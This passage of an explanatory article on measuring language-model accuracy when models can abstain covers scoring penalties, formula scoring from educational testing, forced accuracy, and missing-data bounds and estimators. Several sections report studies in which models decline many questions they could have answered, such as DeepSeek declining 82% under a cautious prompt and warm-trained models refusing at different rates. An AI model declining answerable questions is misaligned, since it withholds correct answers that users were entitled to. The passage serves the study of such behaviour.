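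Their prompt may have contributed to this, because it also included the instruction to "provide your best answer in your own words", which discourages abstaining. A second version added an instruction to use confidence to decide whether to abstain, but it kept the request for a best answer and had little effect. The test therefore doesn't clearly distinguish a failure to weigh the penalty from compliance with that request.

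Zong and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini responded to a reward for abstaining but hardly at all to the penalty for errors. After each abstention, they asked the model for its best guess to check whether it had declined a question it would have got wrong. The thresholds in the table follow from the stated points.

| Points for correct, wrong and abstaining | Answering pays above | Declined, of questions it would get wrong | Declined, of questions it would get right |
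|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +0.4 | 70% | 48.1% | 10.0% |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 99.4% | 47.4% | 9.4% |
| +1, −1, +40 | Never | 77.6% | 32.3% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 barely changed GPT-5 mini's decisions, though it should have made the model decline much more often. The large reward for abstaining did make it decline more, but it still answered about two thirds of the questions it would get right. It should have declined every question, because abstaining earned 40 times as much as a correct answer. The reward seems to have made the model more likely to abstain in general, without the model calculating which choice would earn more.

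Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns credit matters more than how much it earns. That would explain why changing the threshold had so little effect in Moon's test, where the threshold was also the credit for abstaining. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* similarly found that an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

### Following the wording or judging one's own knowledge

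When a new instruction changes the prediction rate, the model may simply be following the wording, or it may be judging which questions it can answer. One way to tell is to compare how often it declines questions it would get wrong with how often it declines those it would get right. The difference between the two rates is zero if the model declines at random and 100 points if it declines exactly the questions it would get wrong. Zong and colleagues measured both rates after telling models to say "I don't know" when uncertain:

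| Model | Declined, of questions it would get wrong | Declined, of questions it would get right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.7% | 53.2% | 34.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47.0% | 16.4% | 30.6 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0% | 99.4% | 0.6 points |

Llama seems to have simply followed the wording of the instruction, since it declined nearly every question, whether or not it would have answered correctly. GPT-5 mini and Gemini were somewhat selective, declining more often when they would have been wrong. GPT-5 mini was slightly more selective than Gemini, but it also declined more than half of the questions it would have got right.

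Moon's "I abstain" line greatly reduced how many questions the 12 models answered, but which ones they answered still depended on what they knew. They answered only 7% to 9% of the questions, and more than 80% of those answers were correct, compared with about 47% if they had chosen questions at random.

A model's confidence also affects which questions it declines to answer. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, separated errors that a model made with unusually high confidence from its other errors, then tested prompts that encouraged honesty to different degrees. Under every prompt, the models were less likely to decline questions that had produced confident errors than questions that had produced other errors. This suggests that their decisions reflected some sense of certainty, even when it was mistaken.

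An instruction can increase refusals without giving a model any new reason to doubt its answer. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked three models questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images. Telling the models to refuse if the image lacked enough evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 points. A vague instruction to refuse any request that "should not be answered" raised them by 18 to 41 points. Moving the evidence instruction from before the question to after it raised refusals by 15 points in one model and lowered them by about 8 in the other two. An instruction to refuse only harmful requests had a much smaller effect, so the models were responding partly to what the instructions meant.

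Training can teach a model to abstain only when it is given a particular instruction. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which told it to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed this instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

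Moon found that an unrelated instruction could also make a model answer far more questions. After training to follow the threshold rule, OLMo 3 answered only 1% of questions at a threshold of 75%. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", the model answered 93% to 94% of the same questions at the same threshold.

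## What a forced answer shows about knowledge

An instruction that makes a model answer far more questions presumably doesn't change what the model knows. To measure that knowledge, a tester can require every model to answer every question. The resulting forced accuracy still counts lucky guesses as correct, a problem that educational testers have worked on since the early 1900s.

### The know-or-guess model

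The simplest model supposes that a test-taker knows the answers to a share *K* of the questions and picks at random on the rest. If *C* is the number of options per question, the expected accuracy is

$$A = K + \frac{1-K}{C}$$

Someone who knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 40 will get about 10 of those guesses right, for an accuracy of about 70%.

The wrong answers give an estimate of the luck. A blind guess fails *C* − 1 times for every time it succeeds, so *W* wrong answers should come with about *W*/(*C* − 1) lucky ones. Subtracting these from the number of right answers, *R*, gives the classical correction for guessing:

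$$S = R - \frac{W}{C-1}$$

In the example, 70 − 30/3 = 60, the number of questions the person knew. Under this rule the expected gain from a blind guess is

$$\frac{1}{C}\times 1 \;-\; \frac{C-1}{C}\times\frac{1}{C-1} = 0$$

Under formula scoring, blind guessing earns nothing on average, the same as leaving the question blank, but a lucky guesser still keeps the points. This is one reason Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, objects to the traditional name "correction for guessing" and prefers "formula scoring". He contrasts it with number-right scoring, which counts only correct answers and is therefore the same as overall accuracy.

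If everyone answers all *N* questions, then *W* = *N* − *R* and the corrected score becomes (*CR* − *N*)/(*C* − 1). This score increases linearly with *R*, so the correction cannot change anyone's rank. It can affect the ranking only when some test-takers leave more blanks than others.

Luck in guessing changes the percentage score less on a longer test. Forty blind guesses among four options produce 10 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. On a 100-question exam, that is 2.7 percentage points, which could easily change the order of two students. On a benchmark of 4,000 questions with the same share of guesses, the standard deviation is only about 0.4 percentage points.

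### Partial knowledge and attractive wrong options

People and models usually have partial knowledge of an answer. For example, the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about who received the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award. The options are Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (an error for Michio), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. Anyone who knows the award goes to a person can rule out Golden Gate and has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly among the rest.

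The table shows what such a guess is worth after the correction, for a question with four options.

| State of knowledge | Chance of being right | Expected corrected points |
|---|---|---|
| Can rule out nothing | 25% | 0 |
| Can rule out one option | 33% | 0.11 |
| Can rule out two options | 50% | 0.33 |
| Knows the answer | 100% | 1 |
| Firmly believes a wrong option | 0% | −0.33 |

Frary works through a case with 15 such questions. A student who can rule out one option on each would guess five right and ten wrong, and score 1⅔ points more than a classmate with the same knowledge who left all 15 blank. The correction makes guessing and omitting equal only for a student who can't rule out any options.

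Attractive wrong options can instead push the corrected score below the number of answers a test-taker knows. Suppose a test-taker knows 60 of 100 answers, believes a wrong option on 20 questions and guesses blindly on the last 20. The expected result is 65 right and 35 wrong, which gives a corrected score of about 53, below the 60 answers the test-taker knew. GPT-4o's errors in the multiple-choice SimpleQA test were very unevenly spread. It most often chose the wrong option that resembled the right one, then the dissimilar one, and least often the unrelated one.

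A model may also favor an option because of its position in the list. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the positions, a model that picks the first option whenever it doesn't know the answer still gets a quarter of those questions right. But if 30% of the correct answers come first, it gets 12 of 40 right instead of 10, and its corrected score rises from 60 to about 63. A preference for a position can also override weak knowledge. When Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same questions 20 times with the options shuffled, its accuracy and confidence varied with the order. They used a setting that makes replies more random, which explains some of the variation. Averaging over several orders reduces the effect of position.

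The correction for guessing also cannot fix a score that is low because the model handles the question format badly. Falcon-7B scores 40.2% on the ARC science questions in the completion style and 25.9% with lettered options, and the correction lowers these scores to about 20% and 1%. The model's knowledge of science is the same under both prompts, so the gap comes from the format.

### Guessing at open questions

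An open question has no list of answers to choose from, so the chance of guessing correctly is usually close to zero, and the know-or-guess model reduces to *A* ≈ *K*. Some open questions are easier to guess, however. A question about someone's birth month has only 12 possible answers, and "the United States" is a decent guess for many questions that ask for a country.

Forcing a model to answer open questions can reveal knowledge that it would not show if it could decline. When GPT-5-mini had to guess on SimpleQA, it gained roughly one correct answer for every ten extra answers. Random guessing would produce far fewer correct answers on questions that ask for a name or an exact date, so much of that gain probably came from partial knowledge.

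What a forced answer measures depends heavily on the test's format. GPT-4o got about 38% of the open SimpleQA questions right while declining only about 1% of them. In the multiple-choice version it scored 63.7%, or 51.6% after correction for blind guessing. The two tests used different samples of questions and perhaps different versions of the model, but the 13-point gap fits Frary's warning that scores corrected this way do not estimate the results of a fill-in-the-blank test. A person who cannot produce a name may still recognize it, and the correction does not remove that advantage.

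### What test-takers leave blank

Educational testers agreed on the arithmetic. They argued mostly about whether people who lose points for wrong answers skip only the questions on which they have no idea, or also some that they could have answered.

The psychometrician Frederic Lord defended formula scoring without the know-or-guess model, which he called "usually totally implausible" in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring* (1974). According to *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*, he assumed instead that people leave blank only those questions on which they would otherwise guess completely at random. If they do, formula scoring gives the better estimate of ability, because replacing 40 blind guesses with 40 blanks keeps the expected score the same and removes the luck. Lord's earlier report, *Formula Scoring and Validity* (1962), quantified the benefit in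 a simplified case. Giving up formula scoring usually did little harm to a test's validity when measured as a correlation, but the loss could look larger when expressed as the number of extra questions needed to make up for it.

Later studies, which Frary summarizes, tested Lord's assumption with mixed results. Cross and Frary (1977) had students go back and answer the questions they had omitted, and the students did better than chance. Rowley and Traub (1977) found the same for questions that students believed they knew nothing about. Angoff and Schrader (1984), using large samples, saw no reason to think that students would have done better than chance on the questions they omitted, but Albanese (1986) reanalyzed their data and found above-chance success in one phase of the study. Frary concluded that formula scoring generally does little good and little harm, and that its use has to be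 weighed against its effect on people who omit too many questions.

In *To Guess or Not to Guess*, Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1992) pointed out that under formula scoring, omitting a question can never raise a test-taker's expected score, because a blind guess is worth zero on average and any partial knowledge makes it worth more. Test-takers who misjudge their own certainty, or who care about something other than the expected score, were central to the case against formula scoring because they are hard to instruct properly. Budescu and Bar-Hillel therefore preferred number-right scoring, which gives everyone a simple reason to answer every question.

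### Boldness as part of the score

In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2012) measured how much willingness to answer can affect a score. She gave 406 people 20 four-option history questions from practice tests for the SAT II, a set of US college admission exams. Everyone could skip questions, and some participants lost a quarter of a point for each wrong answer while others lost nothing. Later in the session, participants had to answer every one of the same questions, so Baldiga could measure their knowledge without the effect of skipping.

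When wrong answers carried no penalty, all but one person answered every question. With the penalty, men skipped 1.57 questions on average and women 2.84. Even a blind guess gained 1/16 of a point on average in this test, so skipping never improved the expected score. Women did not report less confidence in their answers than men, and they skipped more than men who had done equally well in the forced round. They were more averse to risk, but that explained less than half of the gap, according to the abstract of the published version of *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*.

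Among people with the same forced score, women scored nearly half a point lower than men on the 20-point test. Each skipped question lowered the score by almost a quarter of a point, about four times the average gain from a blind guess. The missing answers would have to be right about 40% of the time to be worth that much, compared with 25% by chance. This is indirect evidence against Lord's assumption, although Baldiga's participants were not advised to omit only blind guesses. The forced round was also an imperfect measure because, as Baldiga acknowledges, it counted lucky guesses as knowledge.

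Evidence from real exams is less one-sided. Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, studied about 10,000 math tests in which half the questions gave a point for a blank. Girls left more of those questions blank than boys did, which lowered their scores. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, found that after Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national college entrance exam, the gender gap in skipping shrank and the gap in scores narrowed, mainly among the strongest students.

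However, differences in willingness to guess do not have to produce large differences in scores. Akyol, Key and Krishna, in *Hit or Miss*, estimated from Turkish university entrance exams that penalties for wrong answers make scores considerably more accurate, while differences in attitudes to risk have only a small effect on scores. Perrone and Funk (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, randomly varied which questions on a Spanish economics exam carried a penalty. Women did better than men on both kinds of question, and their lead was larger on those that carried a penalty.

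The SAT is now a forced-answer test in practice, because a sensible student answers every question. It used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question, which is the classical correction for guessing. In 2014 its owner, the College Board, announced that the penalty would end in 2016, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers* (2014). The College Board wanted to discourage "extraneous test-taking strategies", according to Education Week (2014), and also cut the options from five to four. Together, these changes raised the average value of a blind guess from zero to a quarter of a point.

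The best rule may depend on the length of the test. In a model described by the Paris School of Economics, a test with many questions estimates ability better if it gets even weak candidates to answer, but in other conditions it is better to reward them for leaving doubtful questions blank. Language-model benchmarks often have thousands of questions, which weakens the objection that forced guesses add noise. The argument about boldness is stronger for language models than for students. People skipped two or three of the 20 questions in Baldiga's test, while the number skipped by language models given the same prompt can differ by more than half of the questions.

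### Models that answered first and could decline later

Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind forced four models to answer 1,000 multiple-choice SimpleQA questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining. In the second prompt, they falsely warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer and told them that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

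| Model | Forced accuracy | Declined when allowed | Overall accuracy when allowed to decline | Selective accuracy | Net marginal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 13.8% | 76.7% | 66% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 40.1% | 71.4% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 30.0% | 69.1% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 41.6% | 57.1% | 50% |

The last two columns follow from the published shares of right, wrong and declined questions. For Qwen and Gemma, Kumaran and colleagues report selective accuracies two to three points higher than those shares imply.

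DeepSeek had the highest accuracy when forced to answer but the lowest overall accuracy when it could decline, while Gemma went from last to first, even though the models' knowledge hadn't changed. The team left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions under the same cautious prompt, which was too few to study.

If the models' other answers stayed about the same between rounds, net marginal accuracy approximates how well they would have done on the questions they declined. For GPT-4o, the option chosen in the forced round remained its favorite among the four real options on 82% of questions. All four net marginal accuracy figures are far above the 25% expected from blind guessing, and also above the 33% expected from guessing after ruling out the unrelated option. The models knew a good deal about the questions they declined.

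That makes the classical correction fail, as it does for overcautious students. GPT-4o's corrected score was 51.6% when it had to answer. When it could decline, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, for a corrected score of 25.5%. If these scores measured knowledge, the model would have known about half as much when it could decline.

### Confidence before and after the option to decline

Kumaran and colleagues also used the forced round to measure each model's confidence before it could decline. They took the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option and rescaled it, using 1,000 other questions, to match the model's actual accuracy as closely as possible.

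This confidence predicted which questions GPT-4o would later decline. The model was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%, and ten more percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of declining by about 12 points. The effect of confidence was roughly ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording or the ease of finding relevant text on Wikipedia. Still, confidence explained less than half of the variation in individual decisions.

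In a separate step, each model saw its forced answer again and rated in words how likely that answer was to be right. GPT-4o's ratings barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rescaled probabilities scored 0.75. Yet the ratings helped to predict which questions the model declined, even after accounting for the probabilities. If declining depends partly on such a poor signal, that may be one reason the models declined so many questions they could answer.

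To test whether confidence causes declining or only predicts it, Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's internal activity. They measured how this activity differed between questions where Gemma strongly preferred an answer to declining and questions where the preference was weak. They then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked on 500 new questions. Depending on the direction and strength of the change, Gemma declined between 7.0% and 66.5% of the questions. As it declined less, its selective accuracy fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, but its overall accuracy rose from about 20% to about 50% because it answered more questions, with no new knowledge added.

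The experiment is good evidence that willingness to answer can vary separately from knowledge, but weaker evidence that confidence in being right controls the decision to answer. The team built the adjustment from the round in which Gemma could decline, using the margin between the best answer and the option to decline, so it may have directly changed Gemma's inclination to decline. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving between declining and answering. But Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so that shift is nearly the same as the decision. Confidence measured in the forced round, where Gemma could not decline, predicts the decision but has not been shown to cause it.

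In the last round, the team told the models to decline if their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o responded to the threshold, but too cautiously. At a threshold of 46%, it was as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence was 80%. Gemma hardly reacted to the same wording, so the team tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that made it decline everything at a threshold of 100%. A tester who used only the original prompt would have wrongly concluded that Gemma could not follow a threshold.

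### When to force an answer

Testers should measure forced accuracy when they want to know how many questions a model can get right, especially when the models or prompts differ in how readily they decline. It also suits uses where a wrong answer does no more harm than a blank, such as suggesting a first guess that someone will check. On multiple-choice tests, testers should shuffle the options and report the accuracy expected from guessing. Scores corrected for guessing can help readers compare tests with different numbers of options, but they don't measure the share of questions a model could answer without seeing the options.

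Forced accuracy is the wrong measure when someone will rely on the answers and can do something useful with "I don't know". Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right when forced to answer. One can flag 35 of its 40 wrong answers as doubtful, and the other can't flag any. Their forced accuracy is identical, but only the first would be safe to use on its own for questions where an error could do serious harm. Measuring that difference requires letting the models decline, or at least recording their confidence.

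Some questions should not have a forced answer. If a customer's call was never transcribed, any definite answer about the customer's mood is made up, and correcting the score for guessing cannot make it a measure of knowledge. Policy refusals are a separate problem, because an instruction to guess does not address a refusal based on the topic. Counting those refusals as wrong would not produce a forced accuracy, since the model never answered the questions.

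## Comparing prompts that lead a model to answer different questions

A tester who can't get a model to answer every question has to compare prompts using the answers each one produced. Suppose that, given the same 100 questions, a model answers 60 with a zero-shot prompt and all 100 with a few-shot prompt.

| Result | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 60 | 100 |
| Correct answers | 45 | 58 |
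| Overall accuracy | 45% | 58% |
| Selective accuracy | 75% | 58% |
| Correct among the 60 questions answered both times | 45 | 44 |
| Correct among the other 40 | Unknown | 14 |

In this invented example, the few-shot prompt leads by 13 points on overall accuracy, while the zero-shot prompt leads by 17 points on selective accuracy and by one correct answer on the shared questions. One ordinary test can produce all three results.

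The disagreement comes from the unknown entry. If the model would have got 13 of the 40 declined questions right under the zero-shot prompt, the two prompts would tie at 58. Statisticians treat such a gap as missing data, like a blank in a survey. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, apply this idea to classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) that can decline to predict. They try to estimate how well a classifier would have scored if it had not been allowed to abstain. For a language model scored on accuracy, this score is its forced accuracy.

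### Why the answers are missing

In the simplest case, a faulty connection loses 40 of the 100 replies by chance. The lost replies are missing completely at random, and the 60 that remain are a fair sample of the 100. Forced accuracy would be about 75%, the same as selective accuracy.

The few-shot results make this unlikely. With that prompt, the model got 73% of the 60 shared questions right but only 35% of the other 40, so the questions it had declined were probably harder.

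Suppose the tester can sort the questions by difficulty:

| Questions | Asked | Answered with zero-shot prompt | Correct | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Hard | 40 | 10 | 5 | 50% |

The zero-shot figure of 75% comes from a set in which five out of six questions are easy, while the few-shot figure of 58% comes from a set in which only three out of five are. The difference between the two figures therefore reflects both the change of prompt and the larger share of easy questions in the zero-shot set.

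If the model chose at random which easy questions and which hard questions to decline, its answers are "missing at random", which means that which answers are missing depends only on chance after accounting for observed differences, such as difficulty here. The tester can then use the accuracy on the answered questions in each group as an estimate for the whole group. This gives 48 correct answers on the 60 easy questions and 20 on the 40 hard ones, for a forced accuracy of 68%.

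But among hard questions, the model may also be more likely to decline those it would get wrong than those it would get right. The answers are then missing not at random, and even 68% is too high. Forced accuracy is therefore harder to estimate for a model that abstains well. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) explains that when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, the observed data can't determine the average without further assumptions.

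### Comparing only the shared questions

The tester can avoid guessing about the missing answers by comparing the prompts only on questions that the model answered under both, as El Hamdani and colleagues did for part of their legal study. This removes any difference in the mix of questions. In the example, it reduces a 17-point lead in selective accuracy to a lead of one correct answer, 45 against 44.

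A lead that small is weak evidence that one prompt is better. Suppose the model got 41 of the shared questions right with both prompts, four right only with the zero-shot prompt, and three right only with the few-shot prompt. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the seven questions on which the results differ. If each prompt were equally likely to win each of those questions, a split at least as uneven as four to three would be certain, because seven is odd.

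The shared questions also favor the more cautious prompt, which here is the zero-shot one. A model may reach a different answer each time it tries a question, and decline when that answer looks doubtful. If so, declining removes doubtful zero-shot answers from the shared set but not doubtful few-shot answers. The zero-shot prompt would then tend to look slightly better on these questions even if both prompts were equally good.

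The comparison also leaves out the other 40 questions, where a prompt with examples might help most. Adding more prompts makes this worse, because a single prompt that leads the model to decline very often can shrink the shared set to a few easy questions.

When prompts lead a model to answer different questions, it helps to report a second measure that covers every question. In *How Long Will My Language Model Run?*, Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how long computing jobs would take. They measured the average error on valid predictions, and warned that differences in the share of valid replies can change which jobs are included in that average. For one type of job, Claude Opus 5.5 gave valid predictions for 158 of 159 jobs without examples and for all 159 with five examples. On the 158 jobs with valid predictions in both cases, its average error was 5.45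 milliseconds without examples and 5.51 with them. They also reported the share of all predictions that were within a factor of two of the true time, counting invalid replies as misses. With only one invalid reply, the choice between these measures hardly mattered, but the same pair would also work for a model that often failed to answer.

### Worst-case bounds

The tester can also calculate the lowest and highest forced accuracy that the missing answers allow. If *a* is overall accuracy and *p* is the prediction rate, then forced accuracy *F* must satisfy

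$$a \le F \le a + (1-p)$$

provided that the model would keep the answers it has already given. In the example, the zero-shot prompt's forced accuracy is 45% if all 40 missing answers would be wrong and 85% if all would be right. The few-shot prompt scored 58%, so the zero-shot prompt could be anywhere from 13 points worse to 27 points better.

The range is as wide as the share of questions the model left unanswered. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* proves a more general result for ratings on a scale from 1 to *M*, where the width is *M* − 1 times the share missing. It also shows that no narrower range is guaranteed to contain the true value without more information or stronger assumptions.

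Statisticians have long disagreed about whether such wide ranges are useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because the results were often too conservative. Manski applied them to causal questions in 1990. The textbook notes that bounds on a treatment's effect often include zero, as they do in the example, and that the method fails for quantities with no upper limit. It would not work for errors in predicted running times, because a missing prediction could be wrong by any amount.

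In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) defends reporting bounds anyway. He argues that researchers have an incentive to make stronger assumptions than they can defend, because journals and the public reward definite conclusions. He calls the result "incredible certitude". Weaker assumptions give less exact results, but people who disagree about the stronger assumptions can still accept those results. The tester in the example could get a single number by treating the missing answers as a random sample, but few people who had seen the few-shot results would believe that number.

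Bounds are also a good starting point for adding assumptions. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding them one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the range. For the zero-shot prompt, this might look as follows:

| Assumptions | Forced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None about the missing answers | 45% to 85% |
| The model would do no better on the declined questions than on those it answered | 45% to 75% |
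| It would also do at least as well as blind guessing among four options | 55% to 75% |

The last row applies only if the questions are multiple choice. The range still includes the few-shot prompt's 58%, so even with these two fairly safe assumptions we can't tell which prompt is better, though we can rule out the claim that the zero-shot prompt is much worse.

Knowing why replies are missing can also narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) studied a survey of HIV in Malawi in which some test results were missing because data was collected carelessly or people had moved away. It assumed that these reasons were unrelated to whether a person had HIV, and made no such assumption about the other missing results. If network faults caused 10 of the 40 non-answers in the example, the tester can set those 10 aside and treat the other 90 questions as a fair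 sample of the test. The range becomes 45 to 75 correct answers out of 90, or 50% to 83%. The tester should not set aside cut-off replies in the same way, because harder questions may need longer replies.

Kalai and colleagues tested two larger models on SimpleQA. Based on the results with the bare questions, Claude Opus 4.5 would score between 37% and about 70% if it had to answer everything, and GPT-5 between 49% and about 56%. These ranges overlap, so the results couldn't show which model would do better. When told never to abstain, both models scored within their ranges.

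When told to guess, o4-mini scored 0.4 points below its range. Chance could explain a difference this small, but a score can also fall below the lower bound if a new instruction changes answers the model was already giving.

### Dropped refusals in a study of warm models

Bounds are more informative when few replies are missing. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to write in a warmer style and compared them with the originals. They changed the model instead of the prompt, but the same problem arises because the warmer and original versions refused different numbers of questions.

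The warm models made more errors on all four main tests. On MedQA, which the team reworded as questions about a relative's illness, the error rate rose by 8.6 points on average. Ibrahim and colleagues left refusals out of this comparison, including replies in which the model said it did not know. An earlier version of their paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), lists how many refusals they removed from each model's 14,000 MedQA replies:

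| Model | Original version | Warm version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 633 | 50 |
| Llama-8B | 708 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 35 |
| Mistral-Small | 60 | 91 |
| Qwen-32B | 32 | 64 |
| All five | 1,473 (2.1%) | 296 (0.4%) |

The two Llama models refused far less often after warmth training, while Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B refused somewhat more often. A version of Llama-70B trained on the same conversations in a cold style refused 710 times, so further training alone did not reduce refusals.

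The effect of dropping the refusals depends on what the models would have answered. Suppose the original models' error rate on the remaining MedQA replies was 35%, the highest that Ibrahim and colleagues report for them on any test, and the warm models' rate was 43.6%. With the refused questions included, the gap would be smallest, at 7.0 points, if the original models would have answered all of theirs wrongly and the warm models would have answered all of theirs correctly. In the opposite case, it would be 9.6 points. The refusals therefore can't explain the average increase in errors.

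Refusals could matter more for Llama-70B alone. Its original version refused 4.5% of the time and its warm version 0.4%, so the range of possible gaps is 4.9 points wide. With the same two error rates, a gap of 8.6 points could have been anywhere from 5.5 to 10.4 points. Counting every refusal as an error would make the gap 5.9 points.

Llama-70B's own MedQA gap was probably smaller than 8.6 points, since its accuracy on unmodified questions fell by only 4.8 points across all four tests. If the MedQA gap was 4.8 points, the refusals could have reduced it to 1.7 or raised it to 6.6. The warm version would still be less accurate, but the size of the effect would be very uncertain.

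These figures are approximate, partly because the refusal counts include questions with added remarks about the user's feelings or beliefs, while the error rates here are for unmodified questions. The team also identified refusals by searching for listed phrases, which can mistake a hedged answer for a refusal. Reading a sample of the 633 replies would show how many contained answers.

### Estimating missing answers from the answers given

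When too many answers are missing for bounds to be useful, the tester can try to predict them. Choe and colleagues combine two predictions for each question: how likely the model is to answer it, and how likely its answer is to be correct. For question *i*, let *q̂*ᵢ be the estimated chance of an answer and *μ̂*ᵢ the estimated chance that the answer is correct. Let *r*ᵢ be 1 if the model answered and 0 if it didn't, and *s*ᵢ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The estimated forced accuracy over *n* questions is

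$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{\mu}_i + \frac{r_i}{\hat{q}_i}\,(s_i - \hat{\mu}_i)\right]$$

The first term predicts a result for every question, including those the model declined. The second term corrects these predictions using the questions the model answered. An answer to a kind of question the model usually declines gets more weight because it represents more missing answers.

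In the example, the predicted accuracy is 80% on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, so the first term is 68%. The correction is zero because these predictions match the results. Suppose the tester had wrongly predicted 70% for hard questions. The first term would rise to 76%. The model answered ten hard questions and got five right, instead of the predicted seven. Each of these results counts four times because the model answered only a quarter of the hard questions. The correction therefore subtracts eight percentage points, which brings the estimate back to 68%.

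Statisticians call this kind of estimator doubly robust because it still works if one of the two predictions is wrong. If the tester had instead predicted accuracy correctly but misjudged the chances of answering, the correction would have been zero and the estimate would still have been 68%.

Choe and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the classifiers' true accuracies. One classifier would have been 86% accurate without abstaining and the other 74%, but their selective accuracies were 86% and 81%, which made the gap look less than half as large. The researchers used their method to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the true gap in each of 1,000 simulations. The interval missed the true gap 5% of the time with flexible prediction methods, as it should, but every time with simple linear methods, because both predictions were wrong.

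They also compared two image classifiers that were identical except that one abstained more often. The one that abstained more had a selective score 0.06 higher, on a scale that rewards accurate probabilities. The interval for the difference in their scores without abstention ran from −0.005 to 0.018, which includes the true difference of zero.

The method has two main requirements. First, every question must have some chance of being answered. If a model always declines questions about a certain disease, we can't tell from its other answers how well it would do on them. Choe and colleagues suggest that auditors could require companies to supply a version that answers every question at least occasionally. Language models often meet this requirement in part, because they may decline a question on one try and answer it on another, as GPT-4o did with the brain scans. Repeating the zero-shot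 prompt could therefore produce some of the 40 missing answers.

Second, the answers must be missing at random given the question. Choe and colleagues prove that this holds for a classifier tested on new data, because the classifier doesn't see the correct answer when it decides whether to abstain. Their proof holds the exact question fixed, including everything that makes it hard, so models could still tend to decline questions they would get wrong. A tester, however, may have only a rough measure of difficulty. The tester in the example knew only whether each question was easy or hard, so the 68% estimate could still be too high.

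The proof also assumes that a classifier has one fixed prediction for each input. A language model that reasons before it replies may reach the right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next, and decline only when its reasoning has gone badly. Whether it declines is then related to whether its answer would have been right, even when the question is the same. Its accuracy on the tries it answered would therefore overestimate its accuracy if it always had to answer. Another risk with public benchmarks is that a model may have seen the correct answers in training.

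Because of these problems, the method is most useful when a tester has only old results or can't get a model to answer every question. Otherwise, it is usually simpler to ask the model the missing questions.

### Asking the declined questions again

In a forced second pass, the tester repeats the 40 declined questions with an instruction to always answer. Suppose the model gets 15 of them right. With the original 45 correct answers, the zero-shot prompt then has a forced accuracy of 60%, two points above the few-shot prompt. The earlier estimates of 75% and 68% were too high because the model had declined harder questions and, within each level of difficulty, more of the questions it would get wrong.

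The 60% figure comes from an experiment rather than an assumption about the missing answers, but it combines results from two prompts. Adding an instruction to answer may change what the model writes as well as whether it answers. The tester can check this by asking all 100 questions again with the instruction. If the model now gets only 42 right instead of 45 on the 60 questions it originally answered, the instruction may have made its answers worse, and the combined figure of 60% is too high. The few-shot prompt should get the same instruction, so that the two prompts differ only in their examples.

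The wording of the second prompt also matters. Pan and colleagues used a second prompt with ten solved examples, all of them answered. That was reasonable in their study because their first prompts also had ten examples each. In a comparison of zero-shot and few-shot prompts, it would give the zero-shot condition solved examples, which it is meant to exclude.

The model may leave some questions unanswered even in the second pass. Pan and colleagues count these as wrong. When there are many, the tester can instead calculate a range for forced accuracy by treating the unanswered questions as all wrong, then as all right. If the model had answered only 35 of the 40 questions in the second pass and got 15 right, its forced accuracy would be between 60% and 65%.

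### The Refusal Index

The second pass also shows how well the model chose what to decline:

| First pass | Right when it had to answer | Wrong when it had to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 45 | 15 |
| Declined | 15 | 25 |

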